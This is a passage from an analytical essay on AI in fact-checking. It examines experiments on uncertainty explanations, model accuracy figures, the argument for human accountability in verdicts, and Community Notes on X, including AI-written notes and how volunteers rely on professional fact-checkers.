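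The certainty score affected people's choices too. They used the prediction 63% of the time when the score was high and 47% when it was low. But the team had chosen the claims so that high scores accompanied wrong predictions as often as correct ones. People therefore seem to have followed a score that, in this experiment, didn't indicate whether the AI was right. Some of the difference could come from the claims themselves, since there were only two claims for each combination of correctness and certainty.

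### What the evidence contributed

Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of decisions, more often than any other source. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which people followed links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Warren's participants could conveniently read the evidence without leaving the page. But the task also differed, and the instructions presented checking the evidence as one of the steps. Developers can still reasonably conclude that it's worth putting the relevant passage next to the verdict.

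The paper concludes that access to evidence enabled participants to evaluate the AI's output successfully. The experiment can't establish this because every group had access to the evidence. A fourth group without it might have accepted many more of the wrong predictions, or about the same number.

In an additional analysis in Sun's thesis, people followed the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, compared with 64% when they had not. The evidence may not have caused this difference, because people chose whether to use it, and some turned to it because they already distrusted the prediction. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The two percentages also combine correct and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether the evidence made people more accurate or only more reluctant to follow the AI.

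The effect of explanations on reading is better established, because the team assigned the explanations at random. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence. With one, 55% or 57% did, depending on the kind. Both kinds quoted the passages, and many people apparently found the quotations sufficient. This did not measurably increase overreliance in the experiment, where the passages were short and the explanations mostly quoted them accurately. As the team also points out, it would be riskier if a model had quoted selectively from a long report. The experiment recorded what people did, while the American journalist who said she would still open every source was predicting her own behaviour.

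The evidence in the experiment also differed from the evidence fact-checkers work with. The team left out the sources' names so that people's opinions of the sources would not affect the results, and told participants to assume all the passages were reasonably reliable. Participants complained about the missing names and tried to guess a passage's credibility from its style. Some put more trust in passages that contained statistics.

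Participants were supposed to take the sources' reliability for granted, and one claim shows how much this leaves out. The model wrongly predicted, with 73% certainty, that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Both passages came from companies that sell plastic-free tea, and the companies' names were still in the text. A fact-checker would have noticed the commercial interest and looked for the studies that the companies cited.

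### Journalists and laypeople

Professionals may also respond differently to the explanations than laypeople. In Vera Schmitt and colleagues' 2024 experiment, explanations helped laypeople but not journalists. The laypeople reached the journalists' level of accuracy, according to Sun. Perhaps the explanations mostly supplied knowledge or habits of checking that the journalists already had.

A later experiment, reported in *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), complicates this account. In it, 406 crowdworkers and journalists judged news articles with the help of an AI system's rating. One group saw only the article, details such as its source and date, and the rating. A second group also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, while a third got an explanation in ordinary sentences. This time, both journalists and crowdworkers had higher median accuracy with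 the written explanations, but their results also varied more, so the explanations did not help everyone equally. Across the experiment, explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful, but they didn't consistently improve performance and sometimes led to overconfidence.

People wrote the explanations in that experiment, partly from material on Snopes, to imitate an ideal system's output. The gain for journalists is therefore evidence that a good explanation can help professionals, but it gives little indication of whether explanations like the one for the windmill claim would help them. The wider spread also matters to a fact-checking organisation, which publishes every verdict under its own name and so needs all its staff to be reliable.

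Neither of these experiments tested explanations of uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried CLUE with professional fact-checkers. Repeating Warren's experiment with professionals would not be enough, because few would publish a verdict based on two unnamed excerpts. They would almost always choose to do more research, whatever explanation they saw. An explanation of uncertainty is useful to them if it leads them to the weak source or the missing figure sooner. Researchers could measure that by recording what fact-checkers look up next and how long they take to find an error.

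## The argument for assisting fact-checkers rather than replacing them

Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to automate fact-checkers' work completely and instead build systems that support them. Their reasons appear in the interviews, the discussion and the paper's last paragraph, and some are much better supported than others.

| Premise | Basis | Could better models remove it? |
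|---|---|---|
| Many claims are neither true nor false, and judging them takes local knowledge | Interviews and earlier studies of fact-checkers | Largely |
| A verdict lacks authority without reasons that readers can check | Interviews and the profession's own code | No |
| Models carry language and cultural biases | Interviews and tests of language models | Largely |
| Visible dependence on models may erode trust in the press | Conjecture | Partly |
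| A fully automated system may be easier to subvert when politics shift | Conjecture | No |

### What supports each premise

The Ukrainian journalist expected AI to manage technical jobs such as verifying images, but not to explain a misrepresented quotation, which takes cultural background and a sense of what matters to the audience. The system that Altoe and colleagues built on 2024 models had similar trouble with claims about policy, which it misjudged more often than any other type of political claim they tested. One such claim was that Democrats had blocked a bill that would have put the gunman in a Texas church shooting in prison before the attack. A checker has to judge how the law would have worked, because no record can show what would have happened.

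Still, software can handle some claims that are neither true nor false. A language model can write "misleading" and add three sentences of context as easily as it can write "false". Local knowledge is harder for a model to supply, especially where nobody has written it down.

The interviewees' experience with African accents agrees with published tests that found Western-centred biases in language models. Warren and colleagues also cite research in which models favoured text written by other models over text retrieved from the web. An automated fact-checker with this bias would give too little weight to journalists' work. Developers can reduce such biases if someone pays for the data and the testing.

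The premise about authority is different because it rests on objections to unexplained verdicts. One Polish fact-checker said an opaque tool might offer a justification for its verdict but had no warrant, meaning nothing entitles anyone to rely on it. The director who spoke of censorship was thinking of a big company that removes posts without explanation. A fully automatic system that published its sources, searches and reasoning would meet much of both men's objection.

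The argument for keeping people involved also depends on a further premise, that someone must answer for the verdict. If a politician disputes a check, an organisation can reopen it and publish a correction under its own name. Only the organisation can take responsibility in this way, however accurate its software becomes. Accountability therefore requires an identifiable publisher, but this doesn't settle how much of the checking a person has to do.

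Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may lose faith in news organisations that rely on flawed systems or seem to be abdicating their responsibilities, though they cite no study for this. Better models would address the flaws, but a news organisation that relied on them could still seem to be abdicating its responsibilities.

The conclusion mentions subversion in one sentence and does not explain how it would happen. One plausible way is that whoever controls a central system changes its instructions or permitted sources, which would alter every verdict at once. Putting pressure on hundreds of separate organisations takes longer. Organisations that depend on one funder are vulnerable too, as Meta showed when it dropped its American fact-checking partners. But an organisation that loses its funding publishes less, while a captured system can go on publishing under a name that people trust.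 A more capable model would make this worse, because its false verdicts would be more convincing.

### How accurate models are now

The interviews took place in mid-2024, so the premises about what models can do need checking against newer evidence. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a two-week test on questions about emerging news from six regions. Mean accuracy over 12,600 answers was 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about one in 22 questions and GPT-5 on about one in seven. The best systems scored roughly 60% on a comparable test in 2022. Google has since released Gemini 4, so even the 2026 results are becoming outdated.

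Other results are less encouraging. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. A fact-checker would find these questions easy, because election offices publish the answers.

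Models still hallucinate when given the right document. *GauntletScore* (2026), a report on an automated checker, cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models of four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied text. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. According to *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), DeVerna and colleagues found in 2025 that even models with reasoning and web search struggled to verify political claims unless they received curated context.

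These tests cover parts of a fact-check, and none compares a model with a professional doing the whole job. They show that the interviewees' complaints about wrong answers are partly out of date, but also that accuracy varies too much between products and tasks for a newsroom to infer it from a model's general reputation. So even someone who expects models to overtake fact-checkers soon has good reason to want sources they can open.

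Fact-checking organisations have adopted AI tools but still leave the verdict to people. The 29 professionals interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* reported using AI to transcribe, summarise, gather evidence and find earlier checks of the same claim. Many said they saw nothing inherently bad in such tools, but they wanted a person to make the final decision.

### Interests, wishes and unchecked claims

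Fact-checkers have a stake in this question because they would lose their jobs if a system replaced them. Researchers have a stake too. Augenstein's group, for example, develops explanations of automated checks, and these are more valuable if people continue to read them.

In the fact-checkers' defence, the interviewees welcomed help with finding claims and searching for evidence, which take up much of their working time, and mainly resisted help with the verdict. Either a concern for responsibility or a concern for status could explain this, and we can't tell which from the interviews. The argument from accountability therefore has to stand without their testimony, and it can, because it depends on what a publisher owes to its readers and to the people it corrects.

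Fact-checkers may want a feature that doesn't improve their checks. In Warren's experiment, non-experts liked the explanations, but the explanations did not measurably reduce their reliance on wrong predictions. None of these studies measured whether replicable explanations make professionals faster or more accurate. Such explanations could still be worth having, because a politician accused of lying has good reason to follow a check's sources, even if most readers never do, and can't properly contest the verdict without them.

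The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few fact-checkers for the volume of posts people question. In May 2024 there were 439 fact-checking projects in 111 countries, and the number has barely changed since. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) from the Community Notes team at X report that the largest feed of posts that users had questioned averaged about 24,000 a day in June 2026. A user could question a post just by asking the chatbot Grok whether it was true. Shared equally, that would be about 55 posts a day for every fact-checking project in the world, from a single platform. Realistically, most of these posts will not be checked at all unless the check is automated.

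The number of errors also grows with volume. A system that judged every post in the feed and was wrong once in 22 times, the better of the two rates above, would publish about 1,100 wrong verdicts a day. Some would do little harm, but others would label an honest person a liar. The objection is therefore enough to reject a general rule against automatic checks, but it doesn't justify automating all of them. A labelled automatic check with its sources is probably better than no check where mistakes would do little harm and are easy to correct. But a publisher should have a person review a verdict first if getting it wrong could damage a reputation or keep someone from voting.

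### Volunteers instead of professionals

Social media companies have meanwhile tried a different replacement for fact-checkers. Meta used to pay independent organisations to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025 it alleged that fact-checkers were biased and announced that it would end these partnerships in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system modelled on X's. Fact-checkers replied that they undergo regular internal and external reviews of their impartiality, and that they only judged claims, while Meta set the rules for what happened to the posts.

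A volunteer's note appears publicly only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren, Augenstein and colleagues (2025) examined how much these volunteers rely on professionals.

The team downloaded all 1.5 million notes written on X between January 2021 and January 2025. They removed notes in languages other than English, notes on posts that were not misleading, and notes about advertising, spam or phishing, which left 664,000. They then sorted the links in these notes into 13 categories, using lists of known websites first and GPT-4 for the rest.

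At least 5% of the notes linked to a fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. An earlier study found only 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of organisations and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as ordinary news.

The researchers also expected volunteers to need professionals most for conspiracy theories and other broad narratives, which are hard to refute in a few lines. To test this, they had GPT-4 classify 8,000 posts with their notes. Half of the notes cited a fact-checker, and 44% of those dealt with a broad narrative, compared with 22% of the others.

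Borenstein and colleagues say that notes on broad narratives are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. That holds only in their sample, which had equal numbers of notes that cite fact-checkers and notes that don't. Among all helpful notes, 7% cite fact-checkers. If the same pattern holds there, about 13% of notes on broad narratives would cite them, compared with about 5% of the rest. Professional fact-checkers do matter more for conspiracy theories, but most notes on those theories cite other sources.

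The team concludes that volunteers can't produce high-quality notes independently of professional fact-checking. The numbers don't establish this, since 93% of helpful notes contain no link to a professional fact-check. Volunteers could rely on fact-checks more than the links indicate, because a volunteer may read one and cite only the documents it led to. But a count of links can't show how good the notes would be without fact-checkers.

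In *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) call the choice between volunteers and professionals a false dichotomy. Volunteers can cover more topics, and pseudonyms protect them in countries where checking claims is dangerous. But few have the training to investigate a new claim, and the work is unpaid and sometimes distressing. The paper's 16 authors include staff of Full Fact and two other fact-checking organisations.

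Their deeper objection is that Community Notes publishes a note only if opposing groups accept it, whereas fact-checkers establish facts from evidence. A correct note on a divisive subject may therefore never appear. Agreement also takes time, 15.5 hours on average in one study, and by then many people have already seen the post.

They recommend that volunteers deal with familiar, low-risk claims and pass difficult ones to professionals. They also want platforms to let fact-checkers approve correct notes that have stalled for lack of agreement. This would get some of those notes published, but it would also restore the expert authority that Meta says it removed because of bias, and platforms would have to defend the fact-checkers again.

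### Notes written by AI

Augenstein and colleagues were open to AI agents that propose notes, as long as these did not replace human contributors. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Michiel Bakker, one of Augenstein's co-authors, and Haiwen Li then tested one in practice.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe a system in which one model searches the web and X for evidence, and another decides whether a note is needed and writes it. Over three months the system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in between all found the AI notes more helpful on average than the human ones, although every AI note was labelled as such. This is some evidence against the fear that visible use of AI destroys trust, but people who volunteer to rate notes on X may not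 react like newspaper readers.

13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing, because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

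The most common fault distinctive to the AI notes was correcting something that needed no correction. Critical raters marked 37% of AI notes as unnecessary, compared with 26% of human notes, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The Ukrainian journalist predicted this kind of error. The AI writer cited Snopes in 3.9% of its notes and the volunteers in 0.7% of theirs, so in this system at least, automation increased the use of professional fact-checks.

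By June 2026, the AI writer run by X's team was producing 52% of notes shown as helpful. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a helpful note had proposals only from AI, and 30% only from people. People still decide which notes appear, but they do so by rating helpfulness, and X's team trains one of its models on what raters liked before. Raters on both sides can find a note helpful even when it is wrong. An earlier study found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. Neither Miller's team nor Li and Bakker had experts check the new notes for accuracy.

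The arrangement is also relevant to the worry about subversion, because one company, SpaceXAI, operates Community Notes, makes the Grok models and runs the largest AI writer. The company publishes the writer's code and the ratings data, so outsiders can look for manipulation. The volunteers' votes are a further safeguard, as long as the company leaves the decision to them.

The professionals in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* gave their opinions between May and September 2025, so most were probably judging an announced plan for AI notes rather than notes they had seen. They thought AI could draft notes quickly, merge competing ones and find existing fact-checks. They feared that it would invent sources and misread local politics, and many insisted that no AI note should appear without human oversight. One called Community Notes in general "a good idea that has been badly implemented", but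 some followed the notes to see which claims were spreading.

The researchers developed a three-part model from these interviews. Users flag posts, and AI sorts them. Volunteers handle the simple cases with the help of AI drafts, and fact-checkers investigate those that are complex or could do serious harm. This fits the division of labour that Augenstein and colleagues recommend, but it means that software determines which claims reach an expert. If the software wrongly sorts a claim as simple, a fact-checker will see it only if a volunteer notices the mistake and passes the claim on. Fact-checkers would therefore need to see how the software sorted the claims it did not send them.
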